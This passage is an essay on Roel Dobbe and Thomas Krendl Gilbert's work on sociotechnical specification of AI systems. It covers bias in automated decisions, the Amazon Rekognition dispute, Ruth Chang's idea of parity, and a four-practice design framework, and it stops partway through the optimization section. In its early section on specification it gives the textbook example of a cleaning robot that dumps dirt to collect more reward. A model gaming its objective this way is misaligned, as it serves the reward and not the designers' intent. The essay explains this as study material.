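# Roel Dobbe and Thomas Krendl Gilbert on sociotechnical specification in AI

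## Beginnings at Berkeley: the specification problem and the 2018 paper on bias

A sociotechnical specification states whom an AI system serves, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it to account. The term also covers the process of agreeing on these things. The engineer Roel Dobbe and the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert developed the idea between 2018 and 2021 in a short series of papers with colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that engineers cannot use mathematics alone to decide what an AI system should do, because the people it affects may want different things from it. Choosing between those wishes is a political task that somebody carries out, openly or not.

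Dobbe trained in control engineering, the discipline of steering physical systems, such as aircraft or power grids, by measuring what they do and correcting it. According to TU Delft, the Dutch university where he took his first degrees, he began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013 and finished it in 2018. His dissertation, *An Integrative Approach to Data-Driven Monitoring and Control of Electric Distribution Networks* (Dobbe, 2018), is mostly about electricity and develops ways to run local grids that carry a growing share of solar power, but its eighth chapter discusses bias in automated decisions. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, and he then returned to Delft.

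Gilbert designed his own doctorate in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology" and completed it at Berkeley in 2021. In the acknowledgements of *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) thanks the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleague Mark Nitzberg for welcoming him to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that works on making AI systems pursue what people want. CHAI (2021) listed him among its graduates that May and announced his move to Cornell Tech. Dobbe was based in Berkeley's engineering department.

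The two men also belonged to a graduate group called GEESE, for Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in and around Engineering. Dobbe started it in his last year, and in his dissertation he credits "Tom, Nitin and Sarah" with getting it past the planning stage. Gilbert, in his own dissertation, lists his fellow members as McKane Andrus, Sarah Dean, Nitin Kohli, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick. Dean and Kohli wrote the 2018 paper on bias with Dobbe and Gilbert.

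### The specification problem

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing series from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) use the word more broadly, for the things a designer has to define before a system can perform a task, including the environment in which it works, the sensors through which it gets information, the actuators through which it acts, its internal model of the environment, and its objective function.

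The objective function has caused the most worry. It expresses the goal mathematically by giving every outcome a score. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the system receives this score in parts, as a reward after each action, and learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time.

A vacuum-cleaning robot shows how a reasonable-looking reward can go wrong. Suppose the robot earns one point for each unit of dirt it picks up. In a room with ten units of dirt, cleaning the floor once earns ten points, but a robot that dumps the dirt and picks it up again can keep earning points until its battery runs out. The robot is working correctly, since this is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote, but the designer wanted a clean floor. The example comes from a standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, and people in the field often compare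 it to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

Russell thinks that something similar has already happened outside the laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he points to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are usually designed to maximise clicks. One way to get more clicks is to show people what they like, and another is to change people so that their clicking becomes easier to predict. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that the second may be adding to political polarisation.

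### Value alignment as CHAI framed it

Value alignment is the project of making AI systems that act on the values or preferences of the people they serve. Russell's diagnosis is that AI took a wrong turn early, with what he calls the standard model: people fix an objective, and the machine optimises it. That works for chess. In the real world nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly, and a more capable machine pursues the flawed version more effectively. He proposes to replace the standard model with three principles:

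1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

An earlier version, in Scientific American, has "human values" instead of "human preferences". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behaviour" broadly to include commands, requests, inaction and even social structures.

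The second principle matters most because a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to listen to anyone. If it is uncertain, it has a reason to watch people and ask them questions, and under suitable assumptions it has no incentive to stop them from switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put this idea into mathematics. Their starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works backwards to the reward that would explain the behaviour. They saw two flaws in it. A robot that watches a person in the morning learns that the person wants coffee, but nobody needs a robot that wants coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as though the robot were not there, and so it leaves no room for teaching. Their replacement, cooperative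 inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players on the same side, a human and a robot. It goes like this:

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value of θ was beforehand.
2. Both players observe the current state s. The human picks an action h and the robot picks an action r.
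3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ), and each sees what the other did. The robot's strategy can draw on past states and actions only, so the reward does not give θ away.
4. The robot updates its belief about θ. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each θ is proportional to the old probability times the chance that a person with that θ would have done h. The world moves to its next state and the players choose again.

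In a kitchen example with invented numbers, θ is either "coffee" or "tea", and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The person takes down the coffee filters, which someone who wants coffee would do nine times in ten and someone who wants tea would do one time in ten, by mistake. Following the game's arithmetic, the robot raises its probability for coffee to 0.9, and it now makes sense to grind some beans. If the person then puts the filters back and opens the tea tin, and the odds for that action are reversed, the probability returns to 0.5 and the robot would do better to wait or ask. The robot's goal throughout is for the person to get the right drink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to carry forward only the current state and its belief about θ.

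Because both players earn the same reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. The paper's proof uses an example in which a person makes two items and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ at 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, the person would make two staples. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total reward of 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If the person instead makes one of each, the pair earns 0.02 less in the first round, but a robot that expects to be taught then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

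CHAI's researchers knew that the game had limits. Solving it exactly was feasible only for very small problems until Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also let the human make mistakes, provided that the robot has a model of how she makes them. The bigger limit is that the basic game has only one human, who knows θ, and treats misalignment as a lack of information on the robot's side. Russell lists the problem of machines whose actions affect several people with different interests as open. Gilbert later criticized CIRL's assumptions in his own work. The paper that he and Dobbe wrote in 2018 approaches specification through the ordinary prediction software that courts and police forces were then buying, and does not mention CIRL.

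### The 2018 paper on bias

Dobbe, Dean and two colleagues wrote *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) for a workshop on fairness in machine learning in Stockholm. Most researchers in that field were studying bias that a model inherits from its training data. For example, if past lenders turned down a minority group, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same. Dobbe and his colleagues thought this focus was too narrow and returned to three kinds of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had distinguished in 1996: pre-existing bias; technical bias, which enters when people turn human matters into something a computer can handle; and emergent bias, which appears only once people use the system.

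They describe four points at which technical bias can enter a prediction model during its construction. They write the model as f(φ(X);θ), where X is the raw data and φ turns that data into features, the quantities the model uses. f is the type of model, such as a weighted sum, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights. This θ is unrelated to the θ in CIRL, which stands for what a person wants.

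Measurement comes first, because someone has to choose a scale for recording the world before there is any X. The paper's example is Netflix, which replaced its five-star ratings with a simple like or dislike. Stars have an order, while likes and dislikes are only labels, so the change altered how the company represented its viewers and what its software could recommend to them. The paper gives no figures for the size of these effects.

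Modelling bias comes from φ and f. For example, a designer building a model to predict reoffending for a court might reduce each person's history to a count of arrests. A defendant with three arrests for unpaid fines and another with three for assault would then both have the feature value 3, and no value of θ could tell them apart. The authors compare this with data compression: a model with a limited number of parameters has to discard some information, and the designer's choices determine which.

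Label bias concerns Y, the outcome the model learns to predict. The court wants to predict crime but has only arrest records, which depend on where the police were looking as well as on who broke the law. A model can predict these labels very accurately and still be wrong about crime.

The fourth source, optimisation bias, comes from choosing what counts as a good model. In the courtroom, a false positive may send someone to prison needlessly, and a false negative may release someone dangerous. Other researchers had recently proved that this trade-off gets worse when there are two groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A model flags 40 of the 50 and 16 of the 20, so it catches 80% in both groups. It also flags 10 people in the first group and 4 in the second who would not have reoffended, so 80% of its flags are correct in both. But it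 has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 20%, against 4 of 80, or 5%, in the second. When the groups reoffend at different rates and the model is imperfect, no tuning can make all three percentages equal across the groups. The authors ask, "And who gets to decide?" but do not answer the question.

They call this a matter of epistemology, the theory of what counts as knowledge and what justifies a belief. The label is a little grand, but they are right that each of the four steps, though it looks like routine engineering, requires the engineer to make a judgement about what matters that the data cannot settle. For criminal justice, they concluded that machine learning should assist human experts rather than replace them. Dobbe put this more bluntly in his dissertation chapter, an earlier draft of the paper, which says the expert should be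 "in the driver seat".

### Emergent bias and the feedback loop

The second half of the argument reflects Dobbe's training in control engineering. The authors draw a loop with two boxes, a decision-maker and an environment. The decision-maker acts on the environment, and observations of the environment change the next decision. In policing, the decision-maker is the police department and the environment is the city. Control engineers have long known that it is tricky to learn a model of a system while using that model to steer it, because the steering affects the data.

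In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. The department sends all its patrols to the first district, where they record 5 incidents a day. Nobody patrols the second district, so its count stays at 10. After ten days, the first district's count has risen to 61, and its share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 86%. Every record is accurate, and together they appear to strongly support the department's patrol plan.

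The 2018 paper takes its policing case from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which studied a gentler rule. In that model, a single officer visits districts at random, in proportion to the crime on record, and each discovery adds to the record. If the true crime rates are equal, the recorded shares settle at a figure that depends on the starting counts and on luck. If the districts start with 11 and 10 recorded crimes, the first district's share would typically end up within about eleven percentage points of 52%. Neither district ends up with all the visits, but the system never learns that the districts are the same. If the officer instead finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the effect without removing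 it, but Ensign and colleagues also show how to correct the inputs so that the model learns the true rates.

Later work has complicated the policing example without overturning it. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They found feedback bias both in predictive policing and in hot-spot policing, the older and simpler practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime is high. Over the simulated period, the predictive systems were on average fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing, although their bias grew faster. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what an earlier study of Oakland had found. These results come only from simulations, but they suggest that the feedback loop is real, that it can start without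 machine learning, and that which neighbourhood it harms depends on the city and its records. This fits fairly well with the 2018 paper's argument that the problem lies in the coupling between a system and its surroundings.

In their position paper, Dobbe and colleagues report no experiment of their own and openly acknowledge that they don't have full answers. They recommend that people who build such systems keep a transparent record of biases and discuss them with experts in the field concerned, reflect on how their own backgrounds shape the way they frame problems, and practise value-sensitive design, which means working out with users and other affected people which values are at stake. The advice is sensible but hard to test, because the paper doesn't specify how much consultation is enough or what would count as doing it badly.

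The main ideas of the 2018 paper lasted longer than its recommendations. The "Hard Choices" papers, which Dobbe and Gilbert wrote with Yonatan Mintz, extended its claim that technical steps contain value judgements to specification as a whole. The meaning of feedback also widened. In 2018 it was mostly something that goes wrong, but by 2021 it was also the means by which people outside the development team could correct a system. The "affected stakeholders" of the third recommendation later gained a formal definition that includes anyone whom a system affects, directly or indirectly. But the 2018 paper assumed that talking to these people would show a designer which values to build in, and it did not address what to do if they disagreed.

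## 2019 to 2021: the argument that safety is vague

In 2019, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz turned to disagreements about safety, starting with a public dispute over Amazon's facial recognition software. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had argued over one test of the software and could not agree whether the software was safe. Dobbe and colleagues thought better measurement would not have ended the dispute, because "safe" had no boundary that both sides accepted.

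### The Rekognition dispute

Rekognition is a service that Amazon sells to companies and public bodies. It can compare a photograph of a face with a stored collection and return likely matches, each with a confidence score. The customer can set a threshold, and the service leaves out any match that scores below it.

In July 2018 the ACLU of Northern California built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and used Amazon's face recognition software to search it for every current member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested, as Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. People of colour made up 20% of Congress and nearly 40% of the false matches. The test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80%.

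Amazon replied that this was the wrong setting. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, raised the figure to 99%. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) also wrote that police should treat a match as only one input. Amazon reran the test at 99% on a larger dataset and got no false matches. In the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Snow complained that Amazon had moved from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. The ACLU also pointed to a 2017 blog post in which Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office explained how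 to search arrest photos with the threshold set at 85%.

The 2019 paper gets some of this wrong. Dobbe and colleagues write that the ACLU used the arrest photos to "train" Rekognition, but Snow and Wood both describe a database that the ACLU searched, with no training involved. They report Amazon's complaint about a low threshold without mentioning that the threshold was Amazon's default. They also describe matching faces to arrest photos as a task the system was not explicitly meant for, although Amazon had helped a sheriff's office do that. If anything, the corrections help their argument, because by setting the default at 80%, Amazon had already decided how much error was acceptable for every customer who never changed the setting.

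A higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes a police client of Amazon's that used no minimum threshold. Its officers saw the five best candidates however poorly they scored, and an Amazon spokesman praised the department for accepting lower confidence in return for more leads. Part of the ACLU's objection had nothing to do with errors. In its first reply to Amazon, the ACLU argued that changing the threshold "doesn't change the danger" and could even make it worse, because police could use face surveillance to track protesters.

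Dobbe and colleagues divide "safe" into protection from harm, robustness in adverse conditions and resiliency under stress. On protection, they think Amazon and the ACLU were addressing different concerns. Amazon had agreed on settings with its customers, while the ACLU was worried about members of the public who were not party to those contracts. Robustness raises the question of whether engineers should improve the tool until cities can rely on it or cities should first reform their institutions to be ready for it. The answer affects whether engineers or public officials take the blame for a failure.

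Resiliency requires a description of the normal operation a system can return to. The critic Luke Stark, who compares facial recognition to plutonium, thinks almost no use of the technology should count as normal. This part of the analysis is strained, and the authors concede that the dispute was never that abstract. Their point about protection is more convincing. Both parties valued protection and neither disputed the 28 errors, but they disagreed about whom Amazon had to protect.

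### Three responses to vagueness

In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues called vagueness the ultimate source of the indeterminacies in specifying AI systems. The heap paradox, for example, arises because the word "heap" is vague. Removing one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, although at no step did the heap obviously stop being one. Dobbe and colleagues sorted research on AI and society by three philosophical responses to vagueness, and matched each response with a standard for handling conflicts of value and a preferred kind of feedback.

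Epistemicists believe that an exact number of grains separates heaps from non-heaps, but that we don't know it. Applied to values, this means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal, even if nobody can tell which. The authors connect epistemicism with metanormativism, the search for higher-level rules about what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Their example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who proposed scoring options by their "choice-worthiness". The type of feedback they match with epistemicism is preference learning.

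They place research on existential risk and value alignment here, including Russell's principles and CIRL. In the kitchen example, the game assumes from the start that the person wants one drink or the other, so the robot lacks only information. The authors object that behaviour can be hard to observe, or that observing it may require surveillance. That is true, but the objection is too weak to support their argument, because poor data about a real preference is still a problem of missing information.

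Ontic incomparabilists think that even someone who knew everything about the universe could not show that a pile stops being a heap at one grain rather than the next. The authors pair this view with a standard, value pluralism, which holds that no single scheme can rank everything people care about, and with a form of feedback, refusal, in which people reject a system outright. They place queer theorists, critics of fairness metrics, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt in this group. Hildebrandt wants engineers to treat the human self as something that cannot be computed. The authors have some sympathy with refusal but doubt that it can produce a fairer society by itself.

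For semantic indeterminists, the boundary of a word like "heap" depends on how a community uses it. Persians and Romans could draw the line in different places without disagreeing about the sand. The paper calls the matching standard fuzziness. The feedback is equitable outcomes, which in practice means checking a system's results for bias across groups. The paper includes here research on fairness, accountability and transparency, with its many mathematical definitions of fairness, and companies' bias-testing tools. It objects that this approach leaves the difficult decisions to someone else. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI gave providers some discretion over the technical means of complying.

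The sorting of researchers into these categories is rough. The 2019 paper quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wondered whether a mathematical law governs whom people care about, as an example of semantic indeterminacy. The 2021 paper uses the same quotation as an example of epistemicism. The later placement makes more sense, since an epistemicist would expect a hidden law, but the change suggests that the categories describe habits of thought rather than positions these researchers would recognise as their own.

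### Parity and the small-improvement argument

Dobbe and his colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) allows that two options may be on a par, which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

Her small-improvement argument uses a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now:

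1. You taste both, and neither is better than the other.
2. You add whipped cream to the pie, and it now tastes better than the plain pie did.
3. You compare the pie and cream with the sorbet, and it still isn't better than the sorbet.
4. If plain pie and sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the pie would also have been better than the sorbet. It wasn't, so they were not equal.
5. Plain pie is therefore neither better than, worse than nor equal to the sorbet.

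Chang chose taste because you are the authority on your own, so it's hard to argue that you lack information. An epistemicist could reply that your palate is not precise enough to notice a small difference. Chang responds by adding more cream and some cinnamon until the pie has definitely improved. She thinks you could still reasonably find neither dessert better.

This conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, and with the reward functions used in much of AI. The theory's completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them. A utility function gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. If pie and sorbet both score 10, pie with cream must score more than 10, and therefore more than sorbet. So no assignment of single numbers can reproduce all your judgements.

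The argument does not show by itself that the desserts are on a par, because they might not be comparable. Chang uses a "chaining" argument to rule that out. It starts with a terrible sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart, followed by a series of slightly better sculptors ending with Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this looks just like the heap paradox, with "comparable" in place of "heap".

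In 2019, Dobbe and his colleagues illustrated parity with a dieter choosing between a banana and a doughnut. But if the goal is to lose weight, the banana is better. The example shows that people can compare nutrition with taste, which can be explained without parity.

### From uncertainty to indeterminacy

In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues called their whole subject "normative uncertainty". By 2021 they had split it in two. They kept "normative uncertainty" for features of the environment that a system must still learn in order to behave well, and used "normative indeterminacy" for cases where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn.

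Rekognition involves both uncertainty and indeterminacy. It is uncertain how often the software mismatches faces at a threshold of 99%, and Amazon could find out by running more tests. Whether police should search for faces in a crowd at all is indeterminate if the people concerned have not agreed on a standard, and collecting more photographs would not settle the question.

More data can even make things worse. Suppose the person in the CIRL kitchen finds coffee and tea on a par and, over 100 mornings, happens to choose coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. If the robot still assumes that the person is either a coffee-lover or a tea-lover, with the same nine-in-ten figures as before, each choice of coffee multiplies its odds for "coffee-lover" by nine, and each choice of tea divides them by nine. After 100 mornings, its odds for "coffee-lover" are nine to the tenth power, or more than three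 billion to one, although the person prefers neither drink.

A designer could fix this by adding a third possibility, "no preference", which would fit the data far better, but the robot still could not distinguish one kind of missing preference from another. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that behaviour alone cannot show whether a person prefers an option, picks it arbitrarily in a hard choice, or comes to prefer it after deliberating.

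### Problems with the argument

Chang does not think parity is a kind of vagueness. The 2021 paper takes its three positions from Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), where they are explanations of why some options are hard to compare. In her 2017 paper, she rejects indeterminacy as the explanation because, if what you should do were merely indeterminate, you could always settle the matter arbitrarily. In her 2022 chapter *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she calls what remains after such a settlement the problem of "resolutional remainder".

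The Rekognition case illustrates her point. If it is unclear whether 200 grains make a heap, a builder can settle the question by declaring that they do. Amazon can't settle the dispute over Rekognition by declaring that "safe" means a threshold of 99%, because the ACLU can still ask whether police should have the software.

Other philosophers disagree with Chang. In a 2022 volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome argues that these hard comparisons are cases of vagueness, and Chang's chapter follows his. If Broome is right, Dobbe and his colleagues can keep vagueness but not parity, the fourth relation. They can keep parity if Chang is right, but it doesn't come from vagueness. They said in 2019 that they were using parity as a lens and not defending it as the superior philosophy. That is reasonable if the aim is to help engineers notice difficult decisions, but it gives less support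 to their stronger claim that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness about safety.

The stronger claim also needs to allow for richer mathematics. A single utility function cannot represent parity, but a set of them can represent incomplete preferences. Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward functions with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. Here is a version with invented scores for two Rekognition settings:

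| Setting | Useful leads | Protection from false matches | Total if leads count for 40% | Total if leads count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 99% threshold | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 80% threshold, slightly improved | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The two weightings rank 80% and 99% in opposite orders, and still do after the small improvement, although both rank the improved version above the original. This is the pattern of the pie and the sorbet, so a program could flag the choice as hard, but it couldn't determine which setting to use. Averaging the weights gives each original setting a score of 6, but the improved version then wins with 6.25, so the hard choice has become an ordinary tie that any small advantage can break. Wang has not tested the idea on a working system, and distinguishes identifying a hard choice, which such a method might do, from resolving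 one, which takes deliberation. Mathematics can therefore do more than Dobbe and his colleagues suggest, even though it doesn't resolve the choice.

They are also a little unfair to MacAskill. They write that his choice-worthiness function requires one action to be unambiguously better than, worse than or equal to another. But his 2016 paper, *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem*, assumes less than they say, because it was meant for moral theories that rank options without sharing a common scale. It treats each theory as a voter, weighted by how likely you think the theory is to be true. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it.

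The method still has trouble with parity inside a theory. Suppose that, under one theory, the improved 80% setting is better than the original and 99% is on a par with both. The improved setting scores 1, the original scores −1 and 99% scores 0. The count therefore places 99% between the other two in a complete ranking, which contradicts the theory. The paper's main objection still holds, although it applies more to the ranking that the voting produces than to the theories that go into it.

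### Who makes the commitment?

Chang argues that when the reasons on each side of a hard choice are on a par, you can commit to one option by putting your will behind one of its features, which gives you a new reason to choose it. A person choosing between two careers can do this because the choice is about her own life. Dobbe and colleagues openly apply the idea of hard choices to a different setting, where many stakeholders have different interests and unequal power, and they call such choices "inherently political".

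The change is bigger than they suggest. The same two weightings in the table could belong to one police chief who is torn, or to a police chief and a resident who are each sure. In the second case, neither person faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, because each has a clear preference. They have a conflict, and if the chief commits to 80%, the resident has to live with it. As Wang notes, people can also agree completely about values and still find a choice hard. Disagreement is a different problem from parity, and parity does not explain it.

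The 2019 paper gives the people who develop and govern AI systems a duty to mediate such conflicts. The 2021 paper adds that developers should not make the choices on stakeholders' behalf. Neither paper says whose commitment counts if mediation fails. The 2019 paper does allow for not building the system if dissent persists, but that settles the conflict in favor of those who wanted no system.

Amazon itself set the limits on police use of Rekognition, its facial-recognition software. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, the company suspended police use for a year in June 2020, during the backlash over the police killing of George Floyd, and extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason. In 2024 it said the ban covered only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations.

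Chang has since proposed a "Parity Model" for how AI systems handle value-laden decisions, and she wants people to stay in the loop for hard choices. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that a British government grant for AI safety funds the work. In a February 2025 talk, which Cheng (2025) summarised in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she said that AI design contains two fundamental mistakes about human values. She has long disputed the assumption that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she links this assumption to misalignment.

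Chang is more optimistic about design than Dobbe and his colleagues. She wants to rebuild the machine so that it can recognise a hard choice, while they want people to deliberate about the whole system, including whether anyone should build it. Wang objects that handing hard choices back to people is impractical when decisions come fast, as in driving. Chang's approach also does not settle which person should decide. If Rekognition flagged a doubtful match as a hard choice, the obvious person to ask would be the police officer at the screen, and the person in the photograph would have no say.

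## 2021: sociotechnical specification and the four practices of the framework

In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues proposed a way to give people outside the development team, such as the person in the photograph, a say in how an AI system works. They began with the technical specification, which engineers already define. For Rekognition, it would cover the images the software accepts, how it turns a face into numbers, how it scores a pair of faces and the threshold below which it drops a match. An engineer could build the software from it without knowing whether the customer was a wedding photographer or a police force.

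A sociotechnical specification adds whom the system serves, what it is for and who answers for it. The authors define it as the proposed "normativity" of a system, meaning the standards of behaviour that people have agreed to expect of one another. Two police forces could run identical software under different sociotechnical specifications. One might search only for missing children and report every search to a council committee, while the other identifies protesters without reporting its searches to anyone.

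The authors use the same term for the process of agreeing on all this, which is a little confusing. They do so because they expect the statement to change as people learn what the system does, so the process never quite ends.

In his dissertation of the same year, Gilbert also uses the term to mean marking out how one activity fits with the others around it. Braking and signalling are parts of driving, driving is one of several things people do on roads, and roads are part of a city. A company that automates driving therefore also changes the activities around it. Gilbert cites simulations in which self-driving cars could control highway bottlenecks once they made up 10% of traffic, because they would act as moving obstacles and change how everyone else drove. Whoever specifies how the cars behave also specifies how the road is used, including whether people can still cross it on foot.

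The two senses differ on who does the work. In his introduction, Gilbert makes sociotechnical specification the job of the vehicle's designer and leaves other kinds of deliberation to transport planners and a public utilities commission. The joint paper, which the dissertation reprints as a chapter, warns that the job "cannot fall exclusively on the plate of designers or developers". These positions are compatible, since Gilbert wants the commission to settle the political questions, but the two senses are easy to confuse.

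### A cycle of four practices

Engineers often picture AI development as a pipeline from design to deployment. Dobbe and colleagues draw a loop of four practices with no fixed starting point:

| Practice | Question | Dilemma | Judgment asked of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | What is the system for, and who decides? | Inclusion or resolution | Solidarity |
| Featurization | What information should the system use? | Leaving features out or modelling them wrongly | Context discernment |
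| Optimization | How will people judge whether it is safe to use? | Verification or validation | Stewardship |
| Integration | What can people do if it fails them? | Exit or voice | Public accountability |

Development is a loop because later work exposes mistakes in earlier work. After the ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon at first went back only as far as optimization, recommending a higher threshold. But the ACLU was also asking whether police should have the software, which is a question for the first practice, and Amazon did not suspend police use until almost two years later.

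The authors call the practices "cybernetic", after the study of how systems respond to feedback. Most feedback fits the existing specification, such as a police officer's report of a wrong match, which engineers know how to handle. Dissent is feedback that challenges the specification itself. The authors define it as lying "outside the distribution of previous inputs", a phrase from statistics for data unlike any a model has received before. The ACLU's complaint that a new threshold would not remove the danger is dissent because engineers cannot resolve it by changing the threshold.

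They take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who follows John Dewey in treating democracy as a way for a society to learn by experiment. A government tries a policy, and people who live with the results respond through elections and protests. Anderson values dissent because it keeps a majority in check and keeps decisions experimental "rather than simply imposed". The comparison is weak in one respect, because voters can remove a government that ignores them, while the framework sets no penalty for developers who break a "commitment", its term for a pledge they make to stakeholders.

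Dissent would also mean little if the developers had already decided to build the system, because objectors could then change only the details. The authors therefore want to preserve the option of not designing it when people cannot agree and dissent persists. They raise this option under featurization, which is odd because the project has probably already been funded by that stage. Dobbe and colleagues noted in 2019 that a handful of American cities, starting with San Francisco, had used a version of this option by banning their own agencies from using facial recognition. The cities did not need the developers' agreement to do so.

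### Inclusion or resolution

The first practice is to negotiate requirements, assign responsibilities and agree on how to make decisions. Inclusion means involving enough people, with enough power, for the result to be legitimate, while resolution means ending up with requirements that a team can implement. Each new group makes the result more legitimate but also makes agreement harder to reach.

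Dobbe and colleagues had no such practice in 2019, when they analysed Rekognition in three stages: design, training and deployment. But their account of the case shows why they might have added one later. Amazon agreed on settings with its customers, so it achieved resolution with very little inclusion. A fuller process for police use would have involved officers, residents and people whose photographs were in the database. They would have had to decide, for example, whether to keep photographs of people who had not been convicted, and they might well have disagreed.

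Dobbe and colleagues offer a rule for deciding what to settle first, which they connect with solidarity. Developers and stakeholders should resolve in advance any question that would otherwise prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for stakeholders to interpret later in light of their own concerns. Which questions these are depends on what counts as success. For a police force, Rekognition succeeds if it produces useful leads, so the question of whether officers may scan a protest can wait, but for a protester it comes first. Developers and stakeholders therefore have to agree on a purpose, which is the aim of the first practice, before they can apply the rule.

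### Featurization

Featurization, the choice of what a model represents, extends the 2018 paper's argument about arrest counts. Developers can underfeaturize a model by leaving out something that people would want to debate, or misfeaturize it by including something in a distorted form. Face software can have both problems. A matching score omits why someone's photograph is in the database, so the software treats a person whom police arrested by mistake like a convicted robber. A program that labels a face "angry" turns an expression into a claim about what the person feels. Rekognition was used for this kind of sentiment analysis, among other things.

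Fixing one mistake can make the other more likely. Recording the reasons for every arrest would give the software more context, but it would also put more personal data into the system, some of it wrong. More complex models are also harder to explain. The paper's own example is the choice between a deep learning model, which may perform better, and a simpler one that is easier to hold to account. Context discernment, as the paper uses the term, is the ability to rule out features that work technically but don't belong in a particular setting. A police force might exclude emotion labels from interviews even if the labels were fairly accurate.

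In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues had framed this dilemma as "model-based" against "model-free", terms from reinforcement learning. A model-based system plans using a model of its environment, while a model-free system learns directly which actions lead to reward. They applied the terms to Rekognition as a choice between hard-coding limits on how customers could use the software and letting the algorithm use any signal that improved its accuracy. They thought Amazon could have answered the ACLU by automating more of the process, which would have reduced human oversight, or by proposing a governance structure for deciding where the tool was acceptable.

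The terms fit badly, because Rekognition compares pictures and does not choose actions, and a company can limit its customers whichever kind of model it uses. The 2021 version keeps the distinction only as an illustration. Still, hard-coded limits are among the few suggestions in either version that an engineer could implement directly. For example, Amazon could have blocked police accounts from running any search below 99%.

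### Optimization

Optimization includes training a model, tuning it and testing whether it is ready. In testing, engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what people need in the place where they use it.

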